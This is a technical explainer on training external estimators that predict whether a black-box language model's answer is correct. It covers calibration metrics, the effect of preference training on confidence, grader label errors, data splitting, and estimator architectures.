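# Learned external confidence estimators for black-box aligned language models

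## What an external confidence estimator is and when one is needed

An external confidence estimator is a machine-learning model that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. It takes only the question and the text of the answer as input, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Because it doesn't need access to the language model's internals, it suits commercial systems that outsiders can use only by sending a prompt and reading the reply.

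An error by GPT-4 shows why an external confidence estimator is needed. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes a question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark with tempting wrong answers. The question describes an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, who toured with his band, and asks for the surname that follows "Elvis". GPT-4 chose Presley, but the right answer is Perkins, since Presley was not an actor's son. A user who receives only text would see nothing in "Presley" to distinguish it from one of the model's correct answers.

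In what follows, the model that answers is the target model, and the external model is simply the estimator. For a question $Q$ and an answer $A$, the estimator is a function

$$f(Q, A) \approx P(y = 1 \mid Q, A)$$

where $y$ is the correctness label, 1 if a grader judged the answer correct and 0 if not. To build one, a developer collects answers from the target model to questions with known solutions, grades them, and trains the estimator on the results. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, add an optional third input, a tag that names the target model, and leave it out when they score a model absent from the training data.

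A score of 0.3 for "Presley" means that about three in ten of all answers with that score should be right. The score has to describe the group, because "Presley" itself is wrong.

### The target model's own confidence

Training a second model to estimate confidence may be unnecessary if the language model can provide the estimate itself. Researchers obtain a model's own confidence estimate in four main ways.

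The oldest is token probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The product over the $T$ tokens of an answer is the probability of the whole text:

$$p(A \mid Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid Q, a_{<t})$$

Researchers often take the $T$-th root of an answer's probability so that long answers do not get low confidence scores just for being long. The score can still be too low because the answer's probability is split among different phrasings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

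P(True) avoids this by asking a yes-or-no question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true". Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a version that divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which discards any probability assigned to other words.

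Verbalized confidence is what a model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, which may be a percentage or a phrase. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and assigned them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

The last method is agreement among repeated samples. The user asks the model the same question many times with some randomness, groups the replies by meaning, and uses the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 replies per question. A related method, semantic entropy, measures how widely the replies are spread across the groups. Hayes and colleagues estimate that it takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer.

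Token probability and P(True) both require numbers that a text-only interface does not return. Verbalized confidence and agreement need only text.

### Calibration, discrimination and how to measure them

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a confidence score. Scores are well calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct, so that answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the three usual measures.

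Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by score, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the bin's size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score $\hat p_i$ and its label $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

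AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one. A tie counts as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. For AUROC, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here are ten invented answers, six of them correct:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
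|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We compute ECE with five bins of width 0.2. The top bin holds answers 1 to 3, with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of two-thirds. The gap is 0.233 and the bin contains three-tenths of the answers, so it contributes 0.07. Answers 4 to 6 contribute 0.01. Answers 7 and 8 have a mean confidence of 0.5 and one of them is right, so they contribute nothing. Answer 9 is right despite its score of 0.30 and contributes 0.07, and answer 10 contributes 0.01. The total is 0.16.

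The squared differences sum to 2.215, so the Brier score, their average over the ten answers, is 0.22. Almost a third of that sum comes from answer 3, which is incorrect but has a score of 0.85. The six correct and four incorrect answers form 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 17 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

If all ten answers instead receive a score of 0.6, the average accuracy, they fall in one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so ECE is zero. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help someone decide which answers to check, because they are all tied. Halving the original scores preserves their ranking but makes the probabilities far too low.

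| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten original scores | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| The same scores, halved | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The Brier score responds to both properties, so the original scores do slightly better on it than the constant. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The original scores have an ECE of 0.05 with two bins instead of five, and 0.39 with ten. The effect is exaggerated here because there are only ten answers, but it persists in real test sets. Hayes and colleagues use fifteen bins of equal width, while Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

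### What preference training does to the model's own confidence

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting "base models" tend to be well calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model's answers at 0.7 confidence are right only 60% of the time. If right and wrong are treated as the only two outcomes, its average penalty on them is $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$. Lowering the confidence to 0.6 would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Training should find easy improvements like this, and once none remain, the model is calibrated. The argument only works if the model can in effect predict its own answer before writing the first word. Consistent with that, base models in Nakkiran and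 colleagues' tests lost calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step before answering.

Aligned models, the kind companies sell, are trained further. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example conversations. Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers from human comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Neither method has the built-in correction described above. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call the result preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. If 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, the trained model may put nearly all its probability on it. They argue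 that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

In an early public demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. After post-training (all training after pretraining), the match was much worse. The comparison did not isolate which part of post-training was responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to identifying it by testing three versions of Mistral-7B. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

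Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed a Llama model through each stage of Tülu 3, a post-training recipe with public data and checkpoints. Over 22,267 factual questions, they counted near-certain errors, meaning wrong answers with a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95. The base model made 63, the fine-tuned model 258, the DPO model 621, and the final model 852. Near-certain correct answers also increased, so a fairer measure is the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, which by their percentages rose from about 4% to about 13%. The paper's counts for the same base model range from 23 to 63 between tables, so the direction of this change is more trustworthy than its size. The last stage used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and no human preferences, and the errors still increased.

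Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar pattern in six open models. On MMLU, ECE was on average 15.8 percentage points higher in the aligned versions than in the base versions. Changes to the weights accounted for 13.1 points and the chat format for the rest. ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.167 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. The models also assigned higher confidence to an answer when the conversation presented it as their own. P(True) was 15.8 points higher on average for an answer in the assistant's turn than for the same answer in the user's turn, and the stated percentage was 18.1 points higher.

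The evidence that preference training harms calibration is mixed. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu et al., 2023) found that instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses) worsened calibration, and that RLHF afterwards did not worsen it significantly further. Xiao and colleagues chose their four aligned models, with ECE between 0.14 and 0.20, partly because they were badly calibrated, and mention that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests. Xie and colleagues started with a model that had already been through reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 0.163. They report an average ECE of 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.117 after DPO and 0.135 after GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. DPO and GRPO therefore both lowered the error a little. The experiment supports the claim that supervised fine-tuning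 can repair the calibration of such a model.

Post-training as a whole usually damages calibration, but it doesn't have to, and the stage that causes most of the damage seems to vary with the recipe. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a training run on OLMo-2-7B that rewarded calibration as well as correctness. ECE on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for a run that rewarded correctness alone, at almost the same accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier largely fixed the problem for their own RLHF models on several tests without retraining, by dividing the model's raw token scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities.

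Poorly calibrated confidence scores often still discriminate fairly well between correct and incorrect answers. Xie and colleagues measured average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81 for token probabilities and self-evaluation in five open models, most of which had high ECE. But it can be hard to set a useful threshold on such scores. One aligned model's confidence was so concentrated near 0 and 1 that raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions below it only from 25% to 31%. An operator could not have set a threshold that flagged half the answers.

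Agreement among samples may degrade more as a confidence signal. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in aligned ones. When they resampled the near-certain errors of an aligned Mistral model, 68% came back with the same wrong name. Semantic entropy cannot distinguish a consistently repeated mistake from a consistently correct answer.

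### When the interface returns only text

The remedies in the previous section require access to the model. Rescaling needs token probabilities, and retraining needs the weights or at least a fine-tuning service. Hayes and colleagues observe that many commercial interfaces return no token probabilities, that recent models increasingly hide them, and that fine-tuning may not be available either. Customers cannot count on token probabilities even where they are available. Shortly after OpenAI opened up access to them, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) warned in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* that providers might remove them again to defend against security problems.

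The customer also cannot look up how well calibrated a given product is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The remaining options are verbalized confidence and repeated sampling. A trained estimator comfortably outperformed verbalized confidence in tests by Hayes and colleagues, and repeated sampling multiplies the cost.

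An external estimator is worth building when the operator sees only the model's text, must decide whether to deliver or withhold each answer, and can get many graded answers to questions like those users will ask. The last condition is the most likely to fail. Someone running an open model on their own hardware should probably try P(True) with a fitted temperature first, since it needs far fewer graded answers and no second model.

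### Related methods and origins

Several other tools also score answers or questions and are easily confused with the estimator. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the target model's internal activations. It can work well, but it requires the model's weights. A question-only estimator, or assessor, predicts success before the model answers. It can send hard questions elsewhere, but it gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it can't distinguish "Presley" from "Perkins".

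The reward models used in RLHF predict which answer people will prefer, and their scores are not probabilities of being correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models favoured confident answers whether or not they were right. Outcome reward models, also known as verifiers, are more similar to the estimator because they learn from correctness. Developers mostly use them to train a model or to pick the best of several attempts, which depends on how the answers rank rather than on the probabilities themselves. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade the answer. It has not been trained on graded answers from the target model, so it has not learned where that model tends to fail.

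Predicting the quality of a machine's output from the text is an older idea than large language models. Ulmer and colleagues connect it to quality estimation for machine translation, where researchers such as Blatz and colleagues were working in 2004 on judging translations without a human reference. In 2022 Mielke and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, but it read the answering model's hidden states, and they used its predictions to fine-tune that model. In the same year Kadavath and colleagues published P(True), which gets the judgement from the answering model itself. In 2024 Ulmer and colleagues removed the need for access to the model's internals with APRICOT, a fairly small text classifier that reads only the question and the reply and learns from accuracies averaged over similar questions. They tested it on the open model Vicuna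 and on GPT-3.5, with a separate estimator for each. Hayes and colleagues trained a single estimator on the graded answers of seven models and applied it to thirteen others.

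## Making the training labels

An estimator learns from graded answers, so errors in the grades become errors in its scores. The developer has to collect and grade the answers, turn the grades into a training target, and divide the questions between training and testing.

Most developers take their questions from public benchmarks, which come with reference answers. Ulmer and colleagues trained APRICOT on about 12,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, TriviaQA and CoQA. In CoQA, a model answers a series of questions about a passage. For *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ten open models, with nearly 10,000 training examples per model on both MMLU and TriviaQA. They also used Spider, in which the model translates a question into an SQL database query. Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio on 32,419 answers from seven models to questions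 from 20 benchmarks.

The replies should come from the kind of prompt users will send, because the prompt determines what text the estimator receives. Xiao, Patil and colleagues let their models answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions freely, and the replies averaged 198 tokens. Ulmer and colleagues limited Vicuna's replies to 50 tokens. An estimator trained only on such short replies has no examples of page-long reasoning to learn from.

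| | APRICOT | Generalized Correctness Models | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Word overlap or verbatim match | Judge model with the reference answer; exact match for SQL | Matching or a program on 15 benchmarks; GPT-5-mini with a rubric on 5 |
| Reported check of the grader | None | A person helped validate the judge; no error rate | 18 edge cases in 12,972 labels |
| Main training target | Accuracy over similar questions | Correctness label | Correctness label |

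### Grading the answers

The simplest grader is exact match, which compares the answer with the reference after removing trivial differences such as capital letters. It suits option letters and numbers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that comparing letters or normalised numbers also has the advantage of not depending on the length of the reply. However, when the program cannot extract an answer from a reply, the grader scores it as incorrect. If this happens more often with long replies, the labels do depend on length.

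Exact match often marks correct free-text answers as wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people judge 141 answers to open-ended factual questions. Exact match rejected 48 (42%) of the 115 answers judged correct and accepted none of the 26 judged wrong. Some of the 48 were paraphrases, and others failed to match because the benchmark's list of reference answers was incomplete or partly wrong. Accepting any answer that contained a reference answer reduced the wrongly rejected answers to 19 but let in two wrong ones.

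Ulmer and colleagues graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then divides its length by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall). The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

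This score depends strongly on the answer's length. If the reference is the single word "Perkins" and an answer of $n$ words contains it once, precision is $1/n$, recall is 1 and F1 is $2/(n+1)$. A five-word answer therefore passes with 0.33, but a six-word answer fails with 0.29. Ulmer and colleagues fixed this by also accepting any answer that contains the reference verbatim. A wrong answer can still pass, though. If the reference is "Elvis Perkins", the answer "Elvis Presley" shares one of two words and scores 0.5.

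For code and database queries, a grader can run the answer and compare the results. Xiao, Patil and colleagues instead graded answers on Spider by exact match with the reference query. Two differently written queries can return the same rows, so these labels probably count some correct queries as wrong. Running the queries can cause the opposite error, because a wrong query can return the right rows from a small test database.

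The most flexible option is a language-model judge that reads the question, the reference answer and the target model's reply. With the reference, the judge only has to decide whether two answers agree, which is much easier than the estimator's task. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven graders with human judgements of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed best with people, and their grades depended least on answer length. ROUGE-L F1 favoured short answers, and its best cut-off varied between tasks.

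Judges that see only the reference answers are limited by any gaps in them. Feng and colleagues tested several graders on new answers to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They also built a grader called FactForm, which accepts any answer that matches a reference. Otherwise, it consults Wikipedia passages, which it retrieves using only the question so that the answer cannot influence the evidence.

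| Grader | Error on correct answers | Error on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Answer contains a reference | 28% | 6% |
| Yes-or-no judge given the references | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

For graders that give partial scores, the error is the average distance from the right score. The rates also depend on the sample, which Feng and colleagues stratified by the dataset's own labels. Exact match did far worse here than on their first set of answers, probably because many of the new answers came from chatbots that write in full sentences. Human labels also have limits. The two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers, and a third had to decide.

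When a task has no single reference answer, the judge applies a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut et al., 2026) tested seven language models as rubric graders of students' science answers. Averaged over the smaller and the larger models, agreement with the human labels was between 69% and 78%, depending on the dataset and method. The graders' confidence poorly predicted which grades were wrong, with average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.66, so discarding the least confident grades would not improve the labels much. Student answers differ from chatbot answers, and newer judges may do better, but these results are a reason to check rubric labels by hand.

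This matters for Pinocchio because GPT-5-mini graded five of its benchmarks against rubrics. The other fifteen used exact matching, approximate matching or a program. Hayes and colleagues later audited their labels and found grading edge cases in 18 of 12,972, or 0.14%, far below the error rates in the studies above. Many of Pinocchio's benchmarks have short, checkable answers, which explains part of the gap. But the audit covered fewer labels than the training set contains, and Hayes and colleagues do not explain what they counted as an edge case, so 0.14% is weak evidence about the true error rate.

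GPT-5-mini was also one of the seven models whose answers trained Pinocchio. If it graded answers in its own style generously, the estimator could learn to assign too much confidence to answers in that style. The appendix on grading does not compare its grades for its own answers with its grades for other models' answers. Santilli and colleagues warn of a similar problem when one model serves as both the grader and part of the confidence method. They recommend checking any grader against human labels before using it on a new task. With 200 hand-checked answers, a developer can estimate an error rate of 10% to within about four percentage points.

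### What label errors do to an estimator

Suppose a target model is right 60% of the time, and the grader marks 10% of correct answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers correct. The measured accuracy is

$$0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.56$$

A drop of four points looks harmless because the two kinds of error partly cancel. They don't cancel for individual answers. If an answer has a true probability $p$ of being correct, the probability that the grader marks it correct is

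$$q = 0.90p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.85p$$

An estimator that learns these labels perfectly outputs $q$. It gives 0.86 to answers that are right 95% of the time, and it never gives more than 0.90. A test set labelled by the same grader would not reveal the problem, because the scores would match the labels. A developer who knew both error rates could recover $p$ as $(q - 0.05)/0.85$ if the rates were the same for every kind of answer.

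Measured discrimination suffers as well. Of the answers this grader marks correct, 96.4% really are correct, and so are 13.6% of those it marks wrong. If its mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the estimator's scores, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes

$$0.5 + (0.964 - 0.136)(A - 0.5)$$

so that 0.85 shows up as 0.79. Errors of this kind push every method towards 0.5 without favouring any of them.

Errors related to the scores are more serious. Suppose the grader rejects 2% of correct short answers and 18% of correct long ones. If a short answer and a long answer are each 80% likely to be right, the short one has a 0.79 probability of being labeled 1 and the long one has a 0.67 probability. The estimator learns to assign lower confidence to long answers, which improves its measured performance on a test set with the same labels. Santilli and colleagues saw this effect when they tested eight confidence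 methods on four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was a competitive predictor of correctness when the grader measured word overlap, but it came last when language models graded the answers.

Feng and colleagues measured how much harm such errors can do in practice. They asked two models to state their confidence as a percentage, used exact-match labels to fit simple maps from that confidence to a probability, and kept whichever option had the lowest Brier score. On 141 new answers with exact-match labels, the chosen options had a Brier score 0.239 better than the raw percentages. With human labels for the same answers, their score was 0.103 worse. If a system delivered only answers scored at least 0.8, using the chosen options instead of the raw percentages would make it deliver 57 fewer correct answers per hundred and withhold only eight more wrong ones.

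In one of their examples, a fitted map lowered the confidence in a correct answer from 1.00 to 0.72. With the right label, the squared errors are 0 for the raw score and 0.08 for the lowered one, so the raw score is better. Exact match marked the answer wrong, which changes the errors to 1.00 and 0.52 and makes the lowered score look better. The wrong label shifts the difference between the errors by 0.56, twice the gap between the two confidence scores. Exact match made mistakes only on correct answers, so every mistake favoured the less confident option. On a second set of questions, the loss was only 0.017 points and its confidence interval included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An estimator trained on exact-match labels for free text would also be pushed towards low scores.

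### Refusals and answers the grader cannot judge

Hayes and colleagues kept refusals and empty replies in Pinocchio's training data and labelled them incorrect, as most benchmarks do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed popular leaderboards and found only one evaluation that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. The label makes sense if the score is used to decide whether to deliver an answer, because a refusal doesn't answer the question. It makes less sense for VizWiz, one of Pinocchio's benchmarks, because some of its photographs are too poor to answer the question from, and declining is then the right response.

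Labelling refusals as wrong can also make an estimator look better than it is, because refusals are easy to recognise. Suppose a test set has 60 correct answers, 30 wrong answers and 10 refusals. If the estimator has an AUROC of 0.80 on the 90 answers and gives every refusal the lowest score, its overall AUROC is 0.85. Reporting the AUROC with and without refusals would show how much they contribute.

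Counting abstentions as failures can change a conclusion. In the second experiment by Feng and colleagues, counting 32 abstentions this way increased the loss from 0.017 to 0.051 points, and the confidence interval no longer included zero. Dropping answers that the judge declines to grade can also remove mostly correct answers from the training data. When earlier versions of Feng and colleagues' judges returned "cannot judge", between 79% and 89% of the answers were correct.

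### Correctness labels or cluster accuracy

With grades in hand, the obvious training target is the correctness label itself. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the same logarithmic penalty that tends to calibrate base models in pretraining, and it works the same way here. If a share $p$ of the question-answer pairs that look alike to the estimator is correct, and it outputs $q$ for all of them, its average loss is

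$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The derivative is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = p$, so the loss is lowest when the estimator outputs the true conditional probability. Squared error has its minimum at the same point. In practice the training set is finite and few inputs are alike, so a large estimator can instead memorise individual labels.

Ulmer and colleagues tried to reduce this noise by averaging grades over similar questions. They converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then grouped the embeddings. It finds dense groups of any shape without needing to know their number in advance, and leaves isolated points outside every group. The target for question $i$ was the accuracy over its cluster $C(i)$:

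$$t_i = \frac{1}{|C(i)|}\sum_{j \in C(i)} y_j$$

The estimator was trained to minimise the squared error $(\hat p_i - t_i)^2$. The idea resembles work by Lin and colleagues (2022), who used accuracy per question category, but it needs no category labels.

If the target model correctly answers three of the four questions in a cluster about imperial measures, all four answers get a target of 0.75, including the wrong one. Against this target, an estimator that outputs 0.75 for every answer has no error, while one that outputs 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the wrong one has a mean squared error of 0.19. Against the correctness labels, the errors are reversed. Training on cluster accuracy therefore rewards an estimator for predicting how hard a topic is and penalises it for identifying which particular answer is wrong.

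Each answer's own grade is part of its target, which softens the penalty. If the fourth answer had been right, the target would have been 1 instead of 0.75. The smaller the cluster, the more an answer's own grade counts. Most of APRICOT's clusters were small, and many had only the minimum of three questions, so Vicuna's targets bunched around 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Averaging the labels within a cluster of questions gives a steadier target. If a model has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, a single label has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the average of four labels has a standard deviation of 0.22. Averaging only helps if the questions in a cluster are about equally hard. On CoQA, questions in the same cluster had an average embedding similarity of 0.70, against 0.00 for random pairs. But questions on similar topics can differ in difficulty. One TriviaQA cluster mixed questions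 about where golf began with one about the ball game that James Naismith invented.

In 2024 Ulmer and colleagues compared the two targets on both datasets:

| Target model and data | Target | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Correctness label | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| | Cluster accuracy | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | Correctness label | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
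| | Cluster accuracy | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | Correctness label | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| | Cluster accuracy | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | Correctness label | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| | Cluster accuracy | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Cluster accuracy gave a lower ECE every time, though it improved AUROC only on TriviaQA. A footnote makes the calibration result hard to interpret. When training on correctness labels, Ulmer and colleagues weighted the loss so that correct and incorrect answers counted equally overall. This changes the output that minimises the loss. If a share $\pi$ of the training answers is correct, the best output becomes

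$$q = \frac{p/\pi}{p/\pi + (1-p)/(1-\pi)}$$

GPT-3.5 answered 85% of TriviaQA questions correctly, so $\pi = 0.85$. With this value, the weighting should give a score of 0.50 to an answer with an 85% chance of being right, and 0.77 to one with a 95% chance. The weighting alone would make the estimator badly underconfident, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from clustering.

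Later work suggests that correctness labels were not the main problem. Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained on them with ordinary cross-entropy, and their single-model estimators for TriviaQA had ECEs between 0.015 and 0.034. This isn't a direct test, because their target models were different and their estimator was far larger. Hayes and colleagues also returned to correctness labels. Cluster accuracy may still help when graded answers are scarce and the estimator is small, but otherwise correctness labels are the better default because they preserve the difference between right and wrong answers to similar questions. An estimator can also take graded neighbouring questions as input without changing the training label.

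### Finding enough wrong answers

An estimator needs examples of both correct and incorrect answers, but strong models make few mistakes on familiar benchmarks. At 95% accuracy, 5,000 graded answers contain only 250 errors. Hayes and colleagues therefore preferred benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%, and left out MMLU, where accuracy exceeds 85%. Their test set still included some benchmarks outside this range. Accuracy was 88% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, and 85% on HallusionBench, which tests models with misleading images. It was 17% and 19% on the text and image versions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Accuracy over the whole test set was 52%, so there were almost as many incorrect answers as correct ones.

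Questions about images were an important source of errors, because the strongest models still often misread charts, diagrams and photographs. Eleven of the 20 benchmarks use images, and they supplied 17,778 of the 32,419 training answers. Hayes and colleagues tested whether these examples also helped on text. They trained estimators on different numbers of text examples, with and without the image data, and measured AUROC on text questions:

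| Text examples | Text only | With image data added |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| 1,000 | 0.730 | 0.789 |
| 2,500 | 0.791 | 0.815 |

Adding all the image data to 1,000 text examples helped about as much as adding 1,500 more text examples. Image questions are therefore a useful supplement to graded text, but less efficient than collecting more of it. The experiment can't show whether the gain came from the images or just from having more data, since no comparison added an equal number of text answers from other subjects.

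Choosing hard questions for training worsens the estimator's calibration. Suppose 52% of all training answers were correct, but only 50% of those with a certain appearance were. The estimator would output 0.50 for an answer with that appearance. If the target model is right 90% of the time in use, and correct and incorrect answers look the same as they did in training, the probability that such an answer is correct is about 0.89. The estimator could still rank answers very well, but its probabilities would be much too low, so it needs recalibration on answers from the actual task. The same applies if a developer balances the classes by discarding correct answers or weighting the loss.

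### Keeping all answers to a question together

The last step is to split the data, by question if several models have answered each one. Hayes and colleagues put 85% of questions in the training set and 15% in the test set, keeping all models' answers to a question in the same set. Xiao, Patil and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, 5% for recalibration and 25% for testing, with the same split of questions for all models.

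Splitting the answers at random would contaminate the test. Suppose seven models answer each question and 85% of the answers go into training. The chance that a test answer has none of its six counterparts in the training set is $0.15^6$, or about one in 90,000, so nearly every test question would also be a training question. An estimator trained on "Perkins" labelled 1 and "Presley" labelled 0 could score the same names from another model by memory. It would also have learned which questions most models fail. It would have neither advantage on a new question from a user, so the test would overstate how well it works.

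Splitting a benchmark by question can still leak test answers into the training set if some questions are near-duplicates. The TriviaQA clusters that Ulmer and colleagues published include two questions about the country where golf originated. In another cluster, one question asks which outlaw robbed a train in Adair, Iowa, on July 21, 1873, and a second names Jesse James as the robber and asks what he robbed. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, the training set would reveal a test answer. Keeping each cluster entirely in one set prevents this. CoQA has many questions about the same passage, so the natural choice is to split it by passage.

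Cluster targets can also leak test data, because each target averages the grades of several questions. If a developer clusters the questions before splitting the data, grades from the test set can enter the training targets. The developer should split the data first and then cluster only the training questions.

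## Choosing and training the estimator

Once a developer has graded answers, they need a model that takes a question and an answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. APRICOT fine-tunes a text encoder, while Generalized Correctness Models and Pinocchio fine-tune a language model. A developer who can't train a model can instead put graded examples in the prompt of an existing one.

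| | APRICOT | Generalized Correctness Models | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeBERTaV3 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Trainable part | The encoder itself | Low-rank adapters on the query and value matrices | Low-rank adapters on all linear layers |
| Output | One number | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "ii" (correct) against "i" (incorrect) |
| Batch size | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | Chosen by search | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

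### Fine-tuning a text encoder

Ulmer and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, a text encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers rather than generating text. The model is small enough to fine-tune on a single V100, a GPU from 2017. They estimate that each training run emitted 0.05 kg of CO2, which at the carbon intensity they used corresponds to about 0.11 kilowatt-hours. Because each run took so little computation, it was practical to search for good settings. For each combination of target model, dataset and training target, they made 50 short runs with different learning rates and weight decays (penalties on large weights), and kept the settings with the lowest validation loss.

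The encoder reads at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words. That was enough for Vicuna's 50-token answers but would cut off a long solution. Giving the encoder more text didn't reliably help. When Ulmer and colleagues added the target model's step-by-step reasoning to the input, AUROC on CoQA fell from 0.82 to 0.74 for Vicuna and to 0.72 for GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA it fell slightly for Vicuna and stayed the same for GPT-3.5. Adding the target model's verbalized confidence instead never improved AUROC, though it lowered GPT-3.5's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.06 to 0.03.

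None of the three projects trained an encoder and a language model on the same labels. The nearest comparison involves guardrails, classifiers that flag harmful or manipulative inputs to an AI service. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a guardrail's decision was right, and tested them on datasets absent from training. A small neural network that received the guardrail's decision and ready-made embeddings of the input was right about 70% to 73% of the time, depending on the guardrail. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 reached 73% to 76%, but a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached 64% to 68%, less than the embedding network on every guardrail. So a language model isn't always the better choice, and the result depends on which model is fine-tuned.

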